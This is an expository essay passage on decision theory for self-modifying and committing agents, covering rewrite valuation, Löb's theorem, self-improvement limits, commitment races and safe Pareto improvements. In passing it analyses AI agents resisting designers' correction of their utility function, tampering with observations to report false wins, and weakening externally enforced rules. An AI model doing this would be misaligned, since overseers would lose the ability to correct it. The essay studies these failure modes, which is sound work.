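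Schwarz does not regard the mismatch as a flaw, because an agent that thinks about whole plans imagines control it does not have. But his reply requires the agent to treat its own next choice as if somebody else were going to make it, even though the agent will make it moments later with the same aims and evidence. Gauthier and McClennen would deny that a rational agent must see itself that way.

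## How can an agent tell whether a rewritten version of itself will do better?

A CDT agent that rewrites itself to take one box can work out exactly what the new program will do. Most rewrites are harder to judge. An agent that installs a better planner can't list that planner's future choices, because if it could, it wouldn't need the planner. It must also decide whether to judge the results by its current aims or by the aims it will have after the rewrite. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model in which that decision determines whether an agent will wreck itself.

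### Three ways to value a rewrite

At each step in the model, the agent makes a move in the world and names the program that will choose its next action. It can keep its present program by naming it again. In a second version, the agent names a utility function instead, and its next self does whatever is best by that function. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a factor γ for each step of delay, so a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total.

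The agent can value the future in three ways:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that point.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, and predicts it as if its present program would go on choosing.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what the program it is about to install would do.

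Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It gets a reward for legal moves and for winning, and its utility function returns that reward. It then finds a bug that lets it replace this function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent has a discount factor γ of 0.9, and that its reward averages 0.8 per step when it plays well but would average 0.1 if it stopped caring how it played.

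| Agent | Value of staying the same | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | Stays the same |

By the original function, the rewrite is really worth 1.7: 0.8 for the current move and 0.9 for all the careless moves that follow. This doesn't deter the hedonistic agent, because it scores those later moves by the new function. The ignorant agent, like the naive chooser, wrongly assumes that it will carry on as planned. It doesn't aim to damage itself, but it could do so by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

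The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first program is optimal, every program it later installs will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the first program would have chosen. The proof goes step by step, showing that if the next program would do worse in some situation that might arise, choosing it now would lower the value of the present action, and the agent could avoid this by keeping its present program. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) make a small correction: the result holds with probability 1, not in every conceivable case.

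The model lets the realistic agent rewrite itself without penalty. The rewrite would be worth 10 under the new function, but the agent decides using its current function, which counts only chess, and the rewrite would make it bad at chess. Everitt and colleagues prefer this approach to penalising every rewrite, because some rewrites are useful, such as one that lets the agent find the same moves faster.

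The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do, and that neither its utility nor what it observes depends on the rewriting itself. It leaves several problems open. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to fix the mistake. If they meant it to learn its values gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning them. It may also remove any random exploration they built in, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. It may still tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins, because that changes what the agent observes, not what it wants.

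A rewrite might replace the agent's planning with a fixed table of moves. A realistic agent would accept the table if its moves were as good as those found by planning in every position the agent might reach. But the theorem does not cover positions the agent could reach only by playing differently, so the table could be useless there. If a fault in the interface entered the wrong move, the agent might face a position it no longer knew how to play.

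### How small errors grow

Everitt and colleagues' theorem is about a perfect agent, which has nothing to gain by changing how it chooses, so it is little help in working out how a flawed agent should improve. Tětek and colleagues kept the model but made the agent slightly imperfect in one of four ways. They then asked how much it could lose from a given step onwards, compared with the best it could do from there. The figures in the table come from their worst-case formulas. In every row but the last, γ is 0.9 and a perfect record is worth 10.

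| Imperfection | Most it can lose if it cannot rewrite itself | Most it can lose if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices are worth up to 0.1 less than the best | 0.1 | 0.1 at first, 10 by step 45 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 a step | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Its predictions are wrong by up to 0.01 a step | about 1.65 | about 1.65 |
| It uses a γ of 0.9 when the right figure is 0.99 | about 87 out of 100 | about 87 out of 100 |

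Only the first kind of error grows. Let ε be the largest loss the agent might overlook when it chooses. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) · δ at the start, so the agent may overlook a later loss as large as

ε/γ^(t−1)

until this reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the agent sets up a chain of programs, each of which installs the next. They work perfectly for 44 steps and achieve nothing from step 45 onwards. At the start, that failure is worth 10 × 0.9^44, or about 0.097, which is within the agent's margin of error. At step 45 it is worth the full 10.

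Someone who really cares that little about step 45 loses almost nothing. The loss is serious if the designers care about the distant future and discounted it only to make planning manageable. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the collapse could not come until nearly 690 steps had passed.

Tětek and colleagues' comparison favours agents that can't rewrite themselves, because it assumes that such an agent stays within ε of the best choice in every situation it meets. A fixed program can count steps, so one that was only close to optimal as judged at the start could also work for 44 steps and then stop. The danger therefore comes from letting a single, slightly careless choice settle a long future, and rewriting is one way to do that.

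Errors of knowledge do not grow, because an agent that chooses perfectly by slightly wrong standards will reject any successor that does worse by those standards. But they can still cause large losses. The impatient agent in the last row would give up excellent performance from then on for about seven good steps now, whether or not it could rewrite itself.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly, but an agent that removes its own deliberation is especially vulnerable. In an adaptation of one of their examples, the first agent in the table replaces its planner with a fixed rule that fails completely after one unusual observation, which has a 1 per cent chance of occurring on the first step. The failure would mean a loss of 9, so the expected loss is 0.09, and the agent may overlook it. If the unusual observation occurs, the agent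 has no planner left to deal with it. The agent also can't be sure of catching the mistake beforehand by thinking about its own fallibility, because that thinking is subject to the same error.

### Why an agent cannot prove that its copy is right

The agent could instead accept only rewrites that it can prove will raise its expected utility. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of its code under this rule.

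Predicting whether a new version will do better becomes difficult if that version will also act on proofs. Suppose an agent performs an act only when it has proved that the act is safe, and is considering handing over to a successor that uses the same rules of proof but can search for longer. The agent can't check the successor's proofs in advance, because it does not yet have them. It therefore needs to know that any act the successor proves safe is in fact safe. Since both use the same rules, the agent must prove that its own rules never allow a proof that an unsafe act is safe.

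Löb's theorem, which lets certain programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, also prevents a consistent agent from proving that whatever it can prove is true. Let X be the claim that pressing a red button is safe, and suppose the agent has proved that if X is provable, X is true. The theorem implies that the agent can then prove X, so an agent that could prove the same conditional for every claim could prove every claim, including contradictions.

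1. The agent constructs a sentence L, which means "if L is provable, X is true".
2. If L were provable, the agent could prove that it was, and could then use L to prove X. So if L is provable, X is provable.
3. The agent trusts its proofs of X. So if L is provable, X is true.
4. That is exactly what L means, so the agent has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable and, by the third step, X is true.

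The agent has "proved" that the button is safe without looking at it. If it trusted its proofs about every act, it could "prove" every act safe in the same way. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to the use of sentences like L together with three ordinary assumptions: that the agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes whatever its logic proves. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief make these assumptions and become inconsistent once they allow such sentences. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this.

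An agent can often prove that a set of reasoning rules weaker than its own is reliable, so it could trust a successor that uses those rules. But that successor could trust only a successor with still weaker rules, and after many rewrites very little reasoning power would be left.

An agent that accepts only rewrites it can prove are good could be biased towards giving up deliberation. It might be able to prove that a table of a hundred fixed responses is safe by checking each one, but not that a copy of itself is safe. It would then choose the table, even if the copy would do better.

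One way round the obstacle, from *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), is to let the successor think but not act. The first agent decides whether to act on the successor's conclusions. For an agent rewriting itself, this could mean barring changes to some of its code. A reader commenting on the post *seeking collaborators* similarly suggests fixing the top level of the learning algorithm and letting everything below it become very powerful. But the agent then cannot repair a mistake in the part it may not change. The 2013 paper also has a solution that lets the successor act and replaces ordinary proof with a different standard for when the agent may assert something.

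In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a program makes to itself should carry a proof, so that properties of the whole system can be proved. This seems most promising for specific properties. For example, an agent can prove that a new sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one without proving that all its own reasoning is sound.

Programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, so Löb's theorem may be no obstacle to a single, modest rewrite. The theorem matters more for an agent that rewrites itself many times and needs to be very sure of each change. If each of a thousand rewrites has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, there is only a 37 per cent chance that none of them does.

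### Trusting a later choice without proof

People sometimes trust reasoners whose decisions they cannot predict. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would play against Garry Kasparov. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, explains that they knew how it searched for moves, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win. The paper asks how an agent could reason this reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is.

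In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use expected utility instead of proof to judge rewrites, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their model, a rewrite removes later deliberation by fixing in advance how the agent will respond to a later observation. An earlier self trusts a later one if it does not prefer to fix the later one's response.

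They apply this to updateless agents, which choose by the probabilities they had before observing anything. If such an agent chooses its complete policy at once, and only its outward behaviour affects its payoff, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because for any policy that includes a rewrite, another policy produces the same behaviour without one. But Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen its complete policy has no later decisions to trust.

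An agent that makes each choice as it arises may have reason to bind itself. In one example, the agent chooses between a green and a red button, has its memory of the choice wiped, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it will press red. It would do better to bind itself to press green both times.

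Demski and colleagues prove that an agent without such coordination problems will not prefer to rewrite itself if four further assumptions hold. First, the agent is indifferent between making a rewrite and only appearing to make it, as long as it later gives the same response. Second, each rewrite fixes only one response. Third, the agent knows which decision rule it will use later. Fourth, it expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it can identify now. They admit that the last assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

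Like the woman with the job offer, an agent that underrates its later judgement will bind itself unnecessarily. If it could fix a later act worth 8 and expects a free choice to be worth only 7.5, it will give up as much as 0.5 in value to fix the act. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note on this theorem, an agent that underrates its later choice by at most ε will not think any rewrite better by more than ε.

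Experience could help the agent correct its estimate for some kinds of rewrite, but not all. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences. It could follow a fixed rule for a week and compare the results with those of an ordinary week, but it couldn't learn from this how it would do if it could never deliberate again.

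### When better scores make learning impossible

Testing a rewrite before keeping it can also mislead an agent. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that learns to make predictions from examples and can rewrite how it learns. It accepts a rewrite when it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility, as measured on the evidence it has. Even if such a proof is correct, it doesn't show that the agent will do better on new examples.

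Suppose the agent sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its score on the examples it has. A polynomial of degree d can match any labels on d + 1 different points. With 20 examples, the agent can therefore reach a perfect score at degree 19, even if coin tosses decided the labels. In that case, it would be right only half the time on new examples. A coding agent that keeps revising its tools until a program passes the visible tests could go wrong in the same way.

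Wang and colleagues measure a set of predictors by its capacity, or VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of points that the predictors can label in every possible way. For the polynomials this is d + 1. They call a set learnable if a single sample size, the same for every source of examples, is enough to probably bring the agent close to the best predictor in the set. They prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all predictors its rewrites could reach has finite capacity.

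Limiting each version's capacity separately is not enough, because an agent that could move between infinitely many versions might be able to match any labels, even if each version had only one predictor and therefore a capacity of zero.

Their remedy is a rule with two gates. The agent first fixes a large set of predictors with limited capacity, and accepts only rewrites that stay within it. It also tests each rewrite on separate examples, and requires the measured error to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is how far a measured error might be from the true error and τ is the minimum improvement it wants. If ε is 0.02, τ is 0.01 and the present version has a measured error of 0.20, the new version must have a measured error of 0.15 or less. At worst, the old version's true error is 0.18 and the new one's is 0.17, so each accepted rewrite lowers the true error by at least 0.01. An agent whose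 true error starts at 0.20 can therefore accept at most 15 rewrites if the lowest possible error is 0.05.

The agent may have reason to weaken this rule, since the rule blocks changes that would raise the agent's measured utility. Wang and colleagues say that someone must therefore make the rule unchangeable, enforce it from outside, or guard it with a further rule, which would itself need guarding. They do not claim to have solved this problem. A rule that the agent cannot edit is a commitment device. Like Strotz's consumer, the agent needs one because a later choice that looks good at the time may undo the plan.

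The results concern worst-case guarantees and apply to examples drawn independently from a fixed source. Wang and colleagues note that modern machine learning often does far better than such guarantees suggest. Their proof that an agent can keep adding capacity without limit also assumes that its utility function rewards capacity for its own sake. An agent without this motive might stop adding capacity, but only a cap guarantees that it will.

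Replacing deliberation with one fixed rule would easily satisfy a limit on capacity, but it can still be a bad rewrite. A learnable set may contain only bad predictors, and an agent left with a single rule can't learn anything better. Wang and colleagues also prove that switching to a machine with a small, fixed memory can make a learnable problem unlearnable, even if the set of predictors is no more complex than before. An agent that follows a fixed rule to save effort should keep enough memory to notice when the rule stops working, and enough of its old program to replace the rule.

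## What happens when agents commit too early or all at once?

An agent that can still replace its rules can correct a bad one, but others may pressure it into abandoning a good one. In Chicken, a driver gains nothing by locking his steering wheel if the other driver knows he has the key. So an agent that deals with others has reason to commit irrevocably, and to do so first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this can push agents into commitments they have not thought through.

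Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how the present situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, however unjust. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do. Concern for reputation normally discourages them from giving in, since an agent that gives in once can expect to be threatened again. But Kokotajlo thinks this restraint can fail when the stakes are high enough.

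### Two drivers with locks

In the earlier game of Chicken, only one driver had a lock. Now suppose that before the game both drivers simultaneously decide whether to lock their wheels, and then each sees what the other did. If only one locks, he gets 5 and the other swerves and gets 1. If both lock, they crash and get 0. If neither locks, they play the ordinary game, in which each expects 5/3 in the symmetric equilibrium.

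Let c be the probability that the other driver locks. A driver's two options are then worth:

- locking: 5(1 − c)
- not locking: c + (5/3)(1 − c)

In a symmetric equilibrium these must be equal, because otherwise both drivers would always choose the better one. Setting them equal gives (10/3)(1 − c) = c, so c = 10/13. Each driver expects 5 × 3/13 = 15/13, or about 1.15.

| Who locks | Probability | Payoffs |
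|---|---|---|
| Both | 100/169, about 59% | 0 each |
| Only one | 60/169, about 36% | 5 and 1 |
| Neither | 9/169, about 5% | 5/3 each, on average |

Without locks, the drivers would each expect a payoff of about 1.67 and crash 44 per cent of the time. With locks, they crash 62 per cent of the time, including crashes when neither locks. Both would be better off if nobody could lock, yet either would want a lock if the other had none. The game also has equilibria in which one driver always locks and the other never does, but nothing determines which driver locks, so they face their original problem again one stage earlier.

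Adding an earlier stage, in which the drivers can lock immediately or wait and play the game above, makes things worse. Each driver then locks immediately with probability 50/63 and has an expected payoff of only 65/63, or about 1.03. As more stages are added, the expected payoff falls towards 1, which is what a driver gets by giving way to a locked car.

### When thinking weakens an agent's position

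As Kokotajlo describes the race, each agent gradually learns about the others, and its choices at any point respond to the commitments it has learned about so far. Clock time therefore doesn't decide who wins. A driver who has never considered whether the other car might be locked can't be intimidated by the lock, even if it was set hours ago.

Suppose she can look at his wheel before deciding whether to lock her own. If he does not know this and still locks with probability 10/13, she will swerve when he has locked and lock when he has not. She then expects 10/13 × 1 + 3/13 × 5, or 25/13, compared with 15/13 if she does not look. But if he knows she will look, he will always lock, and she will get 1. Predicting his choice can harm her in the same way if he can foresee that she will predict it and adapt.

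An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before its present information arrived. Becoming updateless can itself be a premature commitment, even though it seems to protect an agent well against making one. Kokotajlo says that it is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once", and that agents therefore have a strong incentive to do it early. But no agent can foresee all the consequences of its policies, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory first. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

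He imagines two artificial agents that think about all this briefly and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Years later they meet, find they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and go to war. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

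For example, suppose two agents have 100 units to share. The first values every unit equally, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If the first insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second on the Nash solution, they demand about 117 units in total, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

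Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to rewrite themselves and foresee this problem would commit earlier than is good for them collectively, because they would weigh the benefit of further thought against the risk of committing second. He also responds to the objection that people seldom make brutal threats or fight damaging battles. He argues that a program could bind itself far more easily than a person can, by changing its code, and that some programs may be harder to retaliate against. He says he holds these claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

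### Meeting a possibility one had not conceived of

An agent that commits early may later discover something that would have changed its mind. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes being unaware of a possibility from being uncertain about it. Someone playing a board game may be uncertain which card comes next, but if she is unaware of a crucial rule, she assigns it no probability. Conditioning on evidence will not help her, because that only shifts probability among possibilities she already has in mind.

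Their example is an updateless agent, Alice, who plays Chicken against a predictor. He foresees her policy, moves first, and lets her see his move. Alice gets 0 if she drives on and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he drives on, and −10 in a crash. A normal predictor makes his best move given her policy. A "crazy" one always drives on. If Alice initially assigns probability p to the crazy type, her two main policies compare as follows.

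| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if he drives on | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should therefore always drive on if p is below 0.1, and otherwise plan to swerve if he drives on.

Now suppose the crazy type has never occurred to her. She commits to driving on, expecting a payoff of 0, and realises that the predictor might be crazy only when she sees him drive on. A closed-minded agent would ignore that possibility, keep its commitment and crash.

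An open-minded agent asks what prior probability it *should* have given the crazy type, had it thought of that possibility. It then switches to the policy that would have been best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. If Alice decides that the probability should have been 0.5, always driving on was worth −5, so she swerves. If she decides on 0.05, it was worth −0.5, so she keeps her commitment and crashes, though she could have swerved and lost only 1. She is still updateless in that she adds the new possibility to her prior but does not raise its probability in response to what the predictor has just done.

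The result now depends on the revised prior, and Macé and colleagues do not say how to choose it. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed, but it does not determine the probability of the new one. Critics add that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

An agent that can revise its commitments can be exploited. If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, he can drive on just to make her think of them. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider a policy of keeping the old commitment whenever revising it would let somebody exploit her. At a prior of 0.5, however, that policy gets her −5 on average, which is 4 less than she would get by revising, and it only saves her from losing 1 to a normal predictor. They conclude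 that an agent that endorses its revised prior should accept the risk of exploitation.

The reply seems right about Alice. If she had known of crazy predictors from the start, she would have planned to swerve, and a normal predictor could have exploited her in the same way. But the race can start again, because agents have reason to behave strangely to make others think of strange opponents. Macé and colleagues also allow that an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded, for instance if others could predict a closed-minded policy more easily and so were more likely to yield to it.

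### Will capable agents avoid the trap?

Even an agent that has thought of every possibility must decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns about others. If it responds to them, it can avoid a crash, but they can use its responses to manipulate it. An updateless agent still faces this trade-off and resolves it using its prior, which may differ from other agents' priors.

Suppose two updateless drivers play Chicken with the original payoffs. Each assigns probability h to the other being adaptable, meaning that he will do whatever is best for him given her policy. Otherwise, she expects him to drive on regardless. Always driving on is then worth 5h to her. Swerving whenever he drives on is worth 1, since an adaptable driver will exploit that policy by driving on. So each will always drive on if h is above 0.2. If both put h at 0.5, both expect 2.5 and both crash, although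 neither made a mistake given her prior.

If a driver learns everything first and then chooses what to ignore, the other driver can influence that choice, because it depends on what the first driver has learned.

On a more hopeful view, capable agents will find policies that make aggressive commitments unprofitable. Suppose Alice and Bob get $10 if they can agree how to divide it, and nothing otherwise. Bob demands $6, but Alice thinks $5 each is fair. She can accept his demand with a probability just under 5/6. Bob then expects slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to ask for $5. Alice does not need to commit before Bob does, and two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness will usually still reach a deal.

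Her policy works if the other player takes it into account. A demander who committed himself earlier, expecting others to give in, will ask for $6 anyway, and about one time in six they will both get nothing. He may have had good reason to expect that when he committed himself, so being intelligent would not necessarily have stopped him. A more capable agent will be better at finding ways to cooperate, but its opponents will also be better at getting a little more for themselves.

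*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) defends the hopeful view for artificial superintelligence (ASI), systems far more capable than people. It originally claimed that an agent can easily resist others' influence by not simulating them until it has committed itself. In April 2025 its author added a note admitting a potentially fatal flaw. There the author makes only the much weaker claim that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster, which would still be useful if true.

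### Conditional commitments can still collide

One remedy is a compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect. If the drivers' locks engaged only after an hour, both drivers would see the crash coming and either could cancel. But each would want the other to cancel, so they would be playing Chicken again.

Another remedy is for each agent to make its commitment depend on the other's, like the programs that cooperate with their own copies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that such agents can still make incompatible commitments. In its example, two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting in one of three time slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots,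 the two people don't meet and both get 0.

The first person might expect the second to submit a conditional program, which demands slot 2 but gives way to any program that always demands slot 1. Suppose she thinks he will do this with probability s, and will otherwise submit a program that always demands slot 2. Always demanding slot 1 is then worth 3s to her, while accepting slot 2 is worth 1, so she should always demand slot 1 if s is above 1/3. If he reasons in the same way about her, they will both make inflexible demands and never meet. Both could have submitted conditional programs, but each expected to gain more by exploiting the other's flexibility.

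### Making the clash harmless

Reducing the damage from clashes, rather than preventing them, can leave both agents worse off in Chicken. Suppose airbags raise each driver's payoff in a crash from 0 to 1. Driving on is now never worse than swerving and is sometimes better, so both drivers always drive on and each gets 1, which is less than the 5/3 each expected without airbags.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) avoids this by reducing the damage without changing the incentives of whoever makes the choice. In its example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. The table gives the payoffs if both send armies.

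| | Second country demands | Second country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also leave their armies at home. If both then demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1. But a country with an army can invade one without, so sending an army is better whatever the other country does.

The two parliaments do not know how their commissions will choose, but they can order the commissions to send no armies and to treat conflicting unarmed demands as if they were worth −3, perhaps by tying the commissioners' pay to that figure. The commissions then face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now make conflicting demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would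 have got before.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a new game a safe Pareto improvement on an old one if every original player is certain to do at least as well in it. The parliaments can therefore agree to the new game without estimating the risk of war. If the commissions played the symmetric equilibrium, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and war would break out one time in sixteen. The new orders would then raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

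The certainty depends on two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose an act that is worse than some other act whatever the opponent does, and removing such acts doesn't affect their choices. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption seems more doubtful, because people's choices can depend on how a game is described. For example, a commissioner who feared a fine less than a war would make demands more often. Oesterheld and Conitzer set such effects aside.

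Each parliament's orders must also bind its commission and apply only if the other parliament gives matching orders. Otherwise, one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be a program equilibrium, provided the original game would have given each player at least its threat point.

An agent without a delegate might achieve something similar by changing its own preferences. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" the following year. The agent makes itself dislike some harmless event as much as the harm that others might threaten, so that they can threaten the harmless event instead. Parfit's drug makes threats against the man useless, whereas a surrogate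 goal would leave threats as effective as before but reduce the damage when someone carried them out. A threatener would therefore have little reason to object.

### Agreeing on which improvement to make

A game may have several safe Pareto improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. In the scheduling example, DiGiovanni and colleagues give each program a default demand and a procedure for renegotiating. If both programs can renegotiate and their defaults would clash, each announces a set of outcomes it would accept. This set may depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, both programs use their default demands.

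They show that a player never loses by adding such a procedure if she is sure that nobody will punish her for it. Under similar assumptions, players will also be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee each of them the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each person, which is what each would get by conceding to the other. The guarantee cannot be higher, because players may still hold out against each other for anything above that level.

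The guarantee depends on players keeping the same default demands, which they might not do. In Chicken, it would give each driver a payoff of at least 1 instead of a crash. If both drivers counted on getting exactly 1, they would be in the same position as the drivers with airbags, and both might drive on.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* how to improve the outcomes of Chicken while keeping its incentives intact. In their version, a crash is worth −9 to each driver. If each driver expects the other to swerve, they will not agree to toss a coin over who gives way, because each expects 5 and the coin offers an average of 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and her 0, but she never would because swerving is always better for her.

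Instead of driving, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their papers together. By then, they have already bound themselves to the outcome.

| First driver's paper, second driver's paper | Payoffs in the original game | New payoffs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | She concedes and he pays her 3 |
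| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | She concedes and he pays her 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | She concedes and he pays her 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons to write "dare" or "swerve" as they had to dare or swerve on the road. Whatever they write, neither does worse than before. But they must be prepared to crash five times in twelve when both write "dare", because their incentives stay the same only if that outcome remains bad enough.

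Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own winnings, or sell an outsider a contract that pays according to what the players write. With outside buyers, an improvement exists in almost any game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total. In randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments between players, produced improvements much more often than earlier methods. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to someone who chooses a game for others to play, such as a friend of both players.

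All of these arrangements depend on timing. A driver who has already thrown away her steering wheel cannot promise to swerve seven times in twelve, however good the offer. An agent that feels it must commit early can still include a renegotiation procedure in its commitment. This does not weaken its demand against an opponent who refuses to renegotiate, because the agent then follows its default.
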